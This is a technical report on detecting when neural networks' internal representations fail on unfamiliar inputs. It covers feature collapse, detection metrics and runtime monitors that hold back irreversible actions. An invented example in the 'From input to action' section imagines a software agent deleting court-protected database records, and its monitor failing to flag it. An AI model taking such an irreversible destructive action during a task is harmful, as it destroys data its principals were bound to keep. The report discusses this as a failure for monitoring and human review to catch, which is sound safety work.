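# Detecting when an AI system's internal representations fail on unfamiliar inputs, and holding back irreversible actions

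## Representations, unfamiliar inputs and the path from input to action

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another, and later layers work only on the numbers they receive. These intermediate lists are called representations of the input, and also activations, hidden states or features. Training shapes representations to carry what the network needs for inputs like those in its training data, but does not guarantee this for other inputs. The representation of an unfamiliar input may lack a fact needed for the right decision, and the output can still look normal because the later layers do the same arithmetic on whatever they receive.

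If a program that sorts holiday photographs fails on an unfamiliar input, the result is a mislabelled picture. Failures are more serious in systems that help land aircraft, move robot arms or delete files, where some actions cannot be undone. Engineers therefore run monitoring programs beside such systems to score how abnormal each input, step or run is. They must then decide how far to trust the score, and what to do about a doubtful score just before an irreversible action.

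### What a representation is

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image classifier on three kinds of picture: airplanes, cats and trucks. A classifier of this sort has two parts. A feature extractor, e, turns the picture x into a vector of numbers, e(x). A final layer, c, turns that vector into three scores, one per class, and a standard function called softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

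p(class | x) = softmax(c(e(x)))

In this formula, the final layer's output depends on the picture x only through its vector e(x), so the layer gives two pictures x and x′ the same label with the same confidence whenever e(x) = e(x′), however different they look to a person.

Li and colleagues then showed the classifier pictures of dogs, for which it has no label. The features of these pictures overlapped heavily with those of the cat pictures. The network was working as trained, because its task required features that distinguish cats from trucks and airplanes, but not from dogs.

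### What counts as unfamiliar

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the standard survey of the field, starts from the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y that produced the training data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

An input can be unfamiliar because the conditions have changed. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night, where it receives images with different brightness and contrast. This is covariate shift: the input distribution P(X) changes, but the labels keep their meaning. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a category for which the system has no label, as with the dogs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution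 Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. For a system trained in daylight with no label for bicycles, a bicycle in daylight is a semantic shift, familiar traffic at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both. Under covariate shift, a correct answer is still available and the system may well give it, but under semantic shift, according to Yang and colleagues, the model should not make any prediction.

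Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For the three-class classifier, a dog is a near case because it resembles one of the known classes, and a photographed house number is a far one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades both semantic shift (new classes) and covariate shift (changed conditions) in levels, which describes inputs better than a two-way split. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), detectors meant to find new classes relied mostly on covariate shift. This worked on far cases, where both kinds of shift are large, but the detectors did much worse on near cases and tended to reject familiar classes photographed under new conditions. A good score on far cases is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles near ones.

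The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is hard to draw. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested a ten-class image classifier on progressively brighter versions of its test pictures. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. The factor at which the pictures count as OOD is a matter of choice. The paper also cites earlier work showing that, with data as high-dimensional as images, even ordinary test pictures almost never lie between the training examples, so only the training pictures themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

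### The word "collapse"

In this report, representational collapse means that inputs differ in a way that matters, but their representations do not preserve the difference. This happens, for example, when the representations of dogs fall among those of cats. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term "feature collapse" for this form, in which unfamiliar inputs have features close to those of familiar ones.

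The literature uses "representation collapse" in several senses. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) use it for cases where distinct inputs to a language model produce final representations, from which the model predicts the next word, that become arbitrarily close as the inputs grow longer. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) use it for the loss of generally useful features when a language model is trained further on one narrow task. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), the extreme case is a training run that drives every input to the same vector. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) defines "destructive representation collapse" as the shrinking of the whole set of representations to nearly a single dimension, without recovery. These usages all involve lost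 variety, but they differ on where the loss occurs. The difference matters in practice because a network that has collapsed for every input will usually fail its ordinary tests, while one that collapses only on unfamiliar inputs can pass them all.

Two established terms sound similar but mean something else. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that in neural collapse, each class's features tend to gather at a single point late in a classifier's training, which is often beneficial. In model collapse, generative models get worse over successive generations as they train on text or images that earlier models produced.

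### From input to action

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that monitor an agent as it acts, flag anomalies, and then stop the agent or refer the matter to a person. An invented example shows the steps between the input and that intervention.

A company asks a software agent, a language model that can run commands, to clear out the records of former customers. In the databases in the model's training data, a column named "archived" usually marks records that nobody needs. This company uses the column for records that a court has ordered it to keep. A comment in the table's definition, which is part of the model's *input*, explains this. The *representation* that matters here is the vector the model computes from everything it has read, just before it writes the delete command. The later layers can use the meaning of the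 comment only if this vector carries it. If the vector is instead the same as it would be for a familiar "archived" column, the agent writes a valid command that deletes the protected rows.

A monitor compares the vector with vectors from ordinary runs and returns a *score*, say 0.81. If the threshold is 0.75, this score raises an *alarm*. *Triage* then determines whether the proposed action proceeds, waits for review or is blocked, based on both the alarm and the harm the action could do. Partnership on AI lists deleting or overwriting data among irreversible actions, so the delete command waits for a person to review it. The same alarm might not justify a delay if the command only read the table. While the command is on hold, the agent switches to a *fallback*, a simpler behaviour that needs less trust. In this case, it lists the rows it would have deleted and changes nothing.

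The monitor reads the same vector as the model's later layers. If the collapse is thorough, that vector lies among the ordinary ones, so the monitor gives it a low score and raises no alarm. Triage can still hold the deletion because of the harm it could cause, which is one reason to assess potential harm whether or not the monitor raises an alarm.

### Measuring a monitor

Three numbers recur in tests of monitors.

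AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. If three normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two abnormal ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the abnormal input scores higher in five of the six abnormal-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC stands for the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of mistaken ones at every threshold, and this area equals the pair probability. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. In the experiment with the dogs, Li and colleagues scored each picture by the distance of its features from those of the training classes and got an AUROC of 0.537, so the score was little better than chance at separating the dogs from the pictures the classifier was trained for.

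FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a monitor accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. If a monitor accepts 95 of 100 normal inputs and, at the same threshold, 20 of 50 OOD inputs, its FPR@95 is 40%. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which is easy to misread because "positive" here means "normal". Guérin and colleagues, like most people who work on alarms, use "false positive" in the opposite sense, for a good input that the monitor rejected.

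Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. A monitor that raises 20 alarms in a week, 5 of them before real failures, has a precision of 0.25. Recall is the share of real failures for which the monitor raised an alarm. If there were 10 failures that week, recall was 0.5. Unlike AUROC, precision depends on how common failures are, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare.

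### Novelty, failure and wrong actions from correct representations

All these numbers require first deciding what the monitor should detect. Novelty is often the wrong choice. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, imagines a system that estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of a runway. One picture has an eagle in the top left corner, which no training picture had. Strictly, the picture is OOD, but the runway is as visible as ever, so the estimate should still be good.

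Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope, and they want monitors to detect inputs outside that scope, whether or not the inputs are novel. They used the known source of each picture to simulate a perfect novelty detector, then measured its recall, the share of the classifier's errors that it caught. Across 18 tests with new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar pictures. Recall was lower in the tests with changed conditions.

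That 7% probably makes novelty detection look better than it is, since the figure depends on the mix of inputs. If a classifier that is right on 93.7% of familiar pictures is given 10,000 familiar and 10,000 novel ones, it makes 630 errors on the familiar pictures and is wrong on every novel one. A perfect novelty detector would catch the 10,000 errors on novel pictures, or 94% of the total. If only 1 in 100 pictures is novel, which is closer to many real deployments, a set of 10,000 pictures contains 100 novel ones, and the classifier makes about 624 errors on the rest. The same detector would then catch only 14% of the errors. A detector can also reject correct answers. At a brightness factor of 2, the classifier in the brightness test was still right four times out of five, so a detector that rejected all those pictures would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

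*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to a runway detector with three monitors in series. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the conditions the system was designed for. Another compares the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image with those of the training images. The last runs after the model and compares its internal features with those it had when its detections were correct. The paper classifies every monitor that reads a model's features or outputs as model scope, including most of what the literature calls OOD detection, because an odd activation may come from an odd input or from the model misreading an ordinary one. Tests should therefore grade such a monitor on how well it detects the model's errors, not on how well it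 detects novel inputs.

Few tests go that far. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) target the failure at issue, in which an image looks valid and the output is confident but the features the model relies on are absent. They broke the representation down into 512 component patterns and found that checking for 34 of them was enough for an AUROC of 0.96. The abnormal images were crops that left out all four corners of the runway, so the result shows that the monitor can detect whether there is a runway to locate. On ordinary runway images, the model's median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean error was 4.4, which indicates a minority of large errors. The AUROC does not measure whether the monitor would have caught those.

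Some failures leave the representation intact. Valentin's 2022 framework separately requires that a model recover the relevant features of its input and that it combine them correctly, even in combinations that never occurred in training. Training may have included every pairing of features A and B except B with B. Given that pairing, the model can encode both features faithfully and still compute the wrong answer. The database agent could fail in a similar way. Its activations might encode the court order accurately, and it might still delete the rows because training rewarded finished tasks or because the user's instruction outweighed the comment in the table. A measure of collapse tests only whether the activations still distinguish protected records from disposable ones. In this case they would, so the measure would not detect the failure.

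## Unfamiliar inputs that receive familiar features

Feature collapse removes the signs that an input is unfamiliar before the final layer, or a monitor that reads the features, can use them. It arises because training reduces the loss, a number that depends on how well the network predicts the labels of its training examples. Features that separate the known classes lower the loss, and the rest of the input's content doesn't affect it.

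Suppose every input consists of two numbers, a and b. Training inputs of class A lie near (−1, 0) and those of class B near (1, 0). A feature extractor can discard b without making classification worse on the training data, because b is always close to 0 there. Now an input arrives at (1, 8), far from anything in training. An extractor that keeps only a gives it the feature 1, the typical value for class B. The final layer labels it B with full confidence, and a monitor that measures distance from the training features returns a value near zero.

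Nothing in this example forces b to disappear. A network starts training with random weights, which pass on a little of almost everything in the input, so b is lost only if something in training removes it. Most of the evidence on feature collapse concerns how strong that pressure is and how much of b remains.

### Where the term comes from

Van Amersfoort and colleagues used the term "feature collapse" for cases where unfamiliar inputs do not land far from familiar ones in feature space. The term comes from research on estimating uncertainty with little compute. The usual methods are to train several networks and measure their disagreement (a deep ensemble), or to run one network many times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Both need several passes per input, which is too slow for many systems that act in real time. In 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed DUQ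 (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which needs one pass. It learns a central point for each class in feature space and uses the distance to the nearest one as the uncertainty. The same year, Liu and colleagues proposed SNGP, which replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. DUQ and SNGP both depend on unfamiliar inputs landing far from familiar ones in feature space.

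A year later, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* showed the effect in a picture. The network had to separate two clusters of points on a plane, and the researchers also fed it a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network squashed the whole plane onto a single line. One marked point that had been far from both clusters ended up on top of one of them.

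The paper also identified a cause specific to Gaussian processes applied to learned features. Their training objective includes a penalty, log |K + σ²I|, where K is a table of similarities between pairs of training features, σ² is the assumed noise and the bars denote the determinant. For two inputs with similarity k, the determinant of K is 1 − k². It equals 0.75 when k is 0.5 and about 0.02 when k is 0.99, so the penalty falls as the features move together. By the end of training, the rest of the objective is nearly constant, so further training mainly reduces this penalty, which favours discarding information that distinguishes the inputs.

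Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this failure. One such model, SV-DKL, classified 93.6% of test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its AUROC for telling those pictures from photographed house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance. With a constraint on the feature extractor, described below, the AUROC rose to 0.959. The AUROC of a related model, GPDNN, rose from 0.876 to 0.958. These gains overstate the constraint's effect, though, because the constrained models also used a different network design (a Wide ResNet instead of VGG-19).

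### A proof for training data from one domain

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument about classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. Information about whether an image is an X-ray doesn't help a classifier identify the disease it shows, since every training image is an X-ray, but it is very useful for detecting an unfamiliar input such as a photograph of a dog.

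The proof uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(z) is the average number of bits needed to record z. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits that a reveals about b, and it is zero when the two are independent. Yang and colleagues assume that a picture x consists of class features x_y, which determine the label y, and domain features x_d, which are independent of x_y. All training pictures share one domain label. The representation z is a fixed function of x, and it is sufficient, meaning that it keeps everything in x that helps to predict y. Training minimises the information-bottleneck loss:

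L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The term I(x; z) penalizes every bit the representation keeps about the picture, and I(z; y), weighted by β, rewards bits about the label.

Every sufficient representation carries the same amount of information about the label, so the credit is the same for all of them and only the charge can differ. That charge splits in two:

I(x; z) = I(x_y; z) + I(x_d; z | x_y)

The class part, I(x_y; z), must be at least the information needed for the label. The domain part can be zero without any loss of sufficiency, so it is zero at the minimum. The representation then depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d, so I(x_d; z) = 0.

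For example, suppose slides show one of two equally common tissue types, so the label is worth 1 bit, and are light or dark equally often, regardless of the tissue. A representation that records only the tissue has a loss of 1 − β. One that also records the darkness has a loss of 2 − β, which is worse for any β.

Real networks need not reach this point. Classifiers normally train on a loss that compares predictions with labels and has no explicit penalty for each bit of information retained, so the bottleneck loss is an idealisation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network with many spare parameters and little regularisation may stop well short of full compression. The independence assumption is also strong, because in real images the features that identify a domain often overlap with those that identify a class.

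The theorem also does not fully explain the failure, because mutual information is an average over the training distribution, which contains only one domain. A network can ignore x_d for every value that occurs in training and still react to a value that does not. Only experiments can therefore show what it computes for a photograph of a dog.

For partial compression, Yang and colleagues turn to Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a label from a representation that carries little information about it. Suppose half of the incoming pictures belong to the training domain and half do not. Let d be the correct answer for a picture and P the error rate of the best guess from z. The inequality then becomes

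H_b(P) ≥ 1 − I(d; z)

where H_b(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P). With no information about the domain, P is at least 0.5. With 0.1 bit it is at least about 0.32, and with half a bit about 0.11. A representation that keeps a trace of the domain can still be nearly useless for detection, so the argument does not depend on complete collapse.

### How much real networks lose

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues assembled Domain Bench, a set of 11 single-domain datasets that includes colon pathology, kidney tissue, satellite land use, food, playing cards and yoga poses. For each dataset, they withheld a random third of the classes and trained on the rest, repeating this with five different random choices. They then tested detectors on two kinds of unfamiliar picture. In-domain pictures came from the withheld classes, such as rivers for a network trained only on residential and industrial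 areas. Out-of-domain pictures were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

The simplest detector treats a low top probability from the classifier as a sign of an unfamiliar input. With a ResNet-50 (a common image network) fine-tuned on each dataset, its average FPR@95 was 61.8% in domain and 38.9% out of domain, so it accepted more than a third of the plainly foreign pictures as normal. These averages, and those below, exclude the rock dataset, which turned out to contain more than one domain. On satellite images, the detector did worse with foreign pictures (49.8%) than with unseen types of land (41.3%).

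The paper's abstract incorrectly reports an FPR@95 of 53% for a medical classifier shown handwritten digits. In the detailed results, 53.0% is the colon classifier's average over eight foreign datasets. Its FPR@95 is 38.2% for digits and 96.1% for textures.

Poor detection does not prove that the domain information is gone, because Fano's inequality shows only that good detection requires the information, not that a detector will use it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results suggest that detectors often failed to use information that was there. When they replaced the classifier's top probability with Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input's features with the centres and spread of the training features, the out-of-domain FPR@95 for the same fine-tuned ResNet fell from 38.9% to 16.2%. On kidney tissue it fell from 76.6% to 3.8%, so the features there had evidently kept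 most of the domain information, even though the top probability did not reflect it. On food it fell only from 63.7% to 52.1%, so the features in that network may themselves have lost domain information.

A cleaner test uses DINOv2, an image network trained without labels on a very wide range of pictures. Yang and colleagues scored pictures by their distance from the nearest training examples in DINOv2's feature space, before and after fine-tuning the network on each narrow dataset. Fine-tuning raised the out-of-domain FPR@95 from 0.9% to 25.4%. Because the starting network and the type of score were the same in both cases, this is the paper's best evidence that narrow training destroys, or at least obscures, the information that distinguishes foreign inputs. The loss was only partial, since about three quarters of the foreign pictures were still detected after fine-tuning.

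Yang and colleagues argue that the problem matters in practice because narrow systems do receive foreign inputs, such as when a mislabelled file sends a chest X-ray to a pathology classifier. As evidence that detectors fail even on such neighbouring domains, they cite ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before scoring. It accepted 41.0% of chest X-rays as colon tissue, while the simple top-probability detector accepted 3.3% on the same network. Testing with one detector can therefore make a representation look far more collapsed than it is.

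### Tight clusters and neural collapse

Neural collapse tends to occur when a classifier keeps training long after it has stopped making errors on its training data. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) lists three properties of neural collapse besides the gathering of each class's features at one point. The class points become equally distant from their common centre and spread as far apart as possible. The final layer's weights line up with the directions from that centre to the class points. The final layer also comes to act like a rule that picks the class whose point is nearest to the input's features.

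Jimenez and Katzfuss measure how tightly features cluster by class at a given layer by dividing the spread of features within classes by the total spread. A ratio near 1 means the classes overlap heavily, and a ratio near 0 means each class has become almost a point. They treat a layer as collapsed when the ratio falls below 0.2.

Neural collapse and feature collapse can each occur without the other, so the geometry of the training classes' features does not by itself determine whether an unfamiliar input receives familiar features. If cats form one tight cluster and trucks another, a dog may land in the empty space between them, where the tightness of the clusters makes it easier to detect. But a network that has learned to discard all differences among cats may also discard the differences between cats and dogs.

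Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an extra training term that pulls each class's features together. With CenterLoss, accuracy was slightly higher (93.4% against 93.1%), but a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had a lower average AUROC (0.9366 against 0.9483). Ray suggests that the tighter features leave less room for unfamiliar inputs to stand out. The features may also vary in so few directions that Mahalanobis distance becomes unreliable.

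The difference of 0.0117 comes from a single training run of each version. Ray repeated only the version with CenterLoss, and over five runs its AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The one run without CenterLoss beat all five, which is suggestive, but a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations on one dataset is weak evidence. The paper's discussion also misstates a result from its table. According to the discussion, AUROC on house numbers fell to 0.8914 when the detector's calibration no longer used house numbers, but the table shows a rise from 0.9163 to 0.9222.

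Other researchers have also used neural collapse. Ray reports that Liu and Qin (2025) built a detector that measures the length of an input's feature vector and how closely it aligns with the final layer's weights. Ray also reports that Haas and colleagues (2022) found that rescaling all features to equal length both sped up neural collapse and improved detection. Ray's own detector uses the same rescaling, so the CenterLoss experiment compares two degrees of tightness and provides little evidence about whether some neural collapse is better than none.

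Domain Bench includes Liu and Qin's detector, and its results don't strongly support either side. On the fine-tuned ResNet, the detector had an FPR@95 of 74.5% on withheld classes from the same domain and 36.1% on out-of-domain images. The top-probability detector did better on the withheld classes (61.8%) and only slightly worse on the out-of-domain images (38.9%), and Mahalanobis distance beat both detectors. Whether tight clusters help probably depends on which differences between inputs the network discarded to form them, and measuring tightness can't identify those differences.

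### Keeping distances through the network

DUQ, SNGP and their successors try to prevent feature collapse during training by tying distances between features to distances between inputs. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write this bi-Lipschitz constraint as

K_L · d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d_I(x₁, x₂)

for all inputs x₁ and x₂. Here f is the feature extractor, d_I measures distance between inputs, d_F measures distance between features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound provides sensitivity: inputs that differ must have features that differ. In the example with two numbers, the extractor that kept only a violates it for every positive K_L, since (1, 0) and (1, 8) are 8 apart and have identical features. The upper bound provides smoothness, so that a slight change in the input cannot throw the features across the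 space, which would hurt accuracy on new examples of familiar classes.

DUQ enforces the constraint approximately with a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that grows when small changes in the input move the output too much or too little. SNGP and the two later methods use spectral normalisation, which is faster and more stable. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation divides the weights by this norm and multiplies them by a chosen constant, which limits the stretching to that constant.

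A cap on stretching supplies only the upper bound. The lower one comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, so that the layer computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, and c is below 1, then

(1 − c) ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x₁ − x₂‖

because g can cancel at most a fraction c of the original difference. Two different inputs therefore stay different. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, however. With c = 0.5, ten such layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it almost 58-fold.

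Batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, can also break the guarantee by stretching them. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* reports stretching factors of up to about 12 in trained ResNets. SNGP leaves this step unconstrained, so the paper's method, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), normalises it as well. DUE also uses a different approximation of the Gaussian process, because SNGP's uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even in regions with no training data.

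A strict lower bound is impossible for networks like these. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers and DUE's features consist of 640, and no continuous function can map the larger space into the smaller one without sending some different points to the same place. Training can at most preserve distances among the kinds of picture that turn up in practice. Whether it does depends on the data and isn't mathematically guaranteed.

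Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether DUQ and SNGP needed their special output layers. Their method, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation and residual connections, then fits one bell-shaped distribution per class to the training features. It treats an input as unfamiliar when its features have low density under all of these distributions. DDU uses the classifier's own probabilities separately, to flag ambiguous inputs such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Mukhoti and colleagues found these probabilities unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, where one network could be confident about a picture and another, trained on the same data, could be unsure.

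The table gives the AUROC of each method after training on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain photographs of other things, which are harder to tell apart from CIFAR-10 than house numbers are.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, entropy of its probabilities | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
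| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five networks, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matches an ensemble with a fraction of the computation. The gains over an ordinary classifier are modest, and DUQ does worse than the ordinary classifier on all three tests. The table does not show how much of DDU's advantage comes from the constraint and how much comes from measuring density in feature space.

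A test on handwritten digits suggests that spectral normalisation helps less than is usually claimed. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation separated digits from pictures of clothing, while LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections, gave the two kinds of picture overlapping densities. Jimenez and Katzfuss later tested a ResNet-18 without spectral normalisation. Its AUROC was 0.99, the same to two decimals as the version with spectral normalisation, while VGG-16 scored 0.93. On this easy task, the difference seems to come mostly from the network design.

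In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) varied the strength of the constraint. A stronger constraint should give better uncertainty estimates if these methods work because they keep distances. They trained networks on handwritten digits, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and checked whether the uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. For DUQ, a stronger penalty went with worse results (a correlation of −0.83), and SNGP and DDU showed no clear relation. The method that improved steadily has no bi-Lipschitz constraint and instead requires the features to contain enough information to reconstruct the input. Postels and colleagues also found no strong relation between constraint strength and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

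Their explanation is that distance between images is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Spectral normalisation preserves straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. In a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the picture a distance of 10. Erasing a white object of 8 by 8 pixels from a black background, which might be a distant pedestrian, moves it a distance of 8. The constraint therefore does slightly more to preserve a barely visible change in lighting than the disappearance of the pedestrian.

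For the same reason, the constraint may preserve information that is irrelevant to the task. The eagle in the corner of the runway picture changes the input, so the features of a network that preserves distances must change too, and a monitor that reads them may raise an alarm even though the position estimate is fine. A scanner's watermark on a medical image would have the same effect. The lower bound preserves all differences in proportion to their size in pixels, whether or not they are relevant to the decision.

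This may be part of why a good novelty detector can be a bad error detector. Postels and colleagues measured how well each method's uncertainty separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. On CIFAR-10 images damaged by noise, blur and other corruptions, DDU had an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for the entropy of an ordinary classifier's probabilities and 0.833 for SNGP. On simulated driving scenes with falling light and increasing rain, where the network had to label every pixel, DDU's AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than chance, and the ordinary classifier's was 0.854. SNGP computes uncertainty from its predictions, while DDU uses only where the features lie, and much of what features contain is irrelevant to whether the prediction is correct.

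### Reading an earlier layer

If the information disappears late in the network, a monitor can read it from an earlier layer. Jimenez and Katzfuss measured the ratio of within-class to total spread at every layer of a trained classifier, and the accuracy of a rule that picks the class with the nearest centre. They chose the layer with the highest accuracy among those with a ratio above 0.2, compressed its activations, and fitted a density model to the result. This method does not require retraining the network.

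In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation delayed feature collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but several layers before that point were already accurate. VGG-16 cannot use the spectral normalisation remedy because it has no residual connections, but using features from such a layer raised its AUROC for distinguishing digits from clothing from 0.93 to 1.0. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, predicting from the earlier layer lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

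Ray's results are consistent with this. In the version with CenterLoss, a detector that read an early layer along with the last one had an average AUROC of 0.9366, compared with 0.9270 for the last layer alone, though these figures also come from single runs. Early layers respond to texture and colour, which often reveal a foreign domain. The method needs little enough computation to try on any classifier whose activations are accessible, but it assumes that the ratio, computed from familiar inputs, also indicates where foreign inputs merge with them.

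### A separate network that recognises the domain

Yang and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and place a different network in front of it. This domain filter uses DINOv2 with frozen weights, so narrow training cannot remove anything from it. During setup, DINOv2 computes features for every training picture, and the program records each picture's distance to its 50th-nearest neighbour among them. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these distances.

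The filter computes the same distance for each new picture. If the distance is above the threshold, the filter rejects the picture as belonging to another domain. Otherwise the picture passes to an ordinary detector, which uses the fine-tuned classifier's features to classify the picture as belonging to a known class or not.

Each network handles the distinction it makes better. Frozen DINOv2, scored by nearest-neighbour distance, had an FPR@95 of 0.9% for foreign domains but 79.7% for withheld classes from the same domain. It separates pathology slides from photographs almost perfectly but is nearly useless for telling one type of tissue from another. The fine-tuned ResNet had an FPR@95 of 61.8% for withheld classes and 38.9% for foreign domains, so it is somewhat better at the finer distinction and far worse at the coarse one. Averaging the two scores would make each network less effective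 at the distinction it makes better, so Yang and colleagues apply them in sequence.

The next table shows the FPR@95 of three detectors on the fine-tuned ResNet, alone and behind the filter.

| Detector | Withheld classes, alone | Withheld classes, with filter | Foreign domains, alone | Foreign domains, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 64.3% | 25.8% | 2.5% |
| ReAct | 71.9% | 72.3% | 47.7% | 4.1% |
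| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 60.0% | 16.2% | 11.8% |

The filter removes about nine tenths of the misses on foreign domains when used with nearest neighbours or ReAct. It helps Mahalanobis distance much less on this network, though on the fine-tuned DINOv2 it cut that detector's miss rate from 18.5% to 2.9%. The filter lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's out-of-domain FPR@95 in all five repetitions on every dataset.

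One objection is that DINOv2 may have seen pictures like the foreign ones during its own training. To check this, Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays, assuming that both X-rays and colon slides were new to DINOv2. Its FPR@95 for telling them apart was 0.1%. This result is reassuring about medical images, but it covers only one pair of domains, and the two look nothing alike.

The filter depends on the training data coming from a single domain. The rock dataset contains close-ups of minerals, rock formations in the landscape and, in one case, a kitchen with a marble countertop. Such outliers raised the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. Pictures from other domains fell below it, and the FPR@95 with the filter and nearest neighbours was 52.5%. Setting the threshold at the 98th percentile instead of the 99th cut this to 27.9%, but the filter then rejects at least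 2% of normal pictures, however good the detector behind it is. Users of such a filter should check the training examples with the largest distances before setting the threshold.

The filter changes almost nothing on withheld classes, which it is not meant to catch. These pictures share the domain of the training data, so they pass through to the ordinary detector, which accepts 60% or more of them at this threshold. Nothing in the training of a land-use classifier that has never seen a river required it to learn what distinguishes rivers from the classes it knows. The same is true of DINOv2, which does worse on these pictures by itself, at 79.7%. Neither network in this combination reliably distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that they closely resemble.

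## Outputs that drift to a default answer

In feature collapse, an unfamiliar input receives the features of a familiar one. The signal from an unfamiliar input can also shrink as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, which are constants set during training. If the product is small, the biases determine most of the result, and very different inputs get nearly the same answer.

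Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, hypothesised that as images or texts become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend towards a predictable default, the optimal constant solution (OCS). This is the single output that would minimise average training loss if the network could not see its input.

### The best answer without an input

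The optimal constant solution is

f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct answer for example i and L is the loss. The inputs do not appear in the formula, so the default depends only on the training answers and the loss.

Suppose a network estimates ages from photographs, and the ages in its training data are 20, 30 and 70. The best constant output under squared error is the mean, 40. A network trained with a Gaussian loss outputs both a mean and a standard deviation, and its best constant output is a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of about 22. Both networks would drift towards 40 on a strange photograph, but only the second would also output a standard deviation that signals 40 is a guess.

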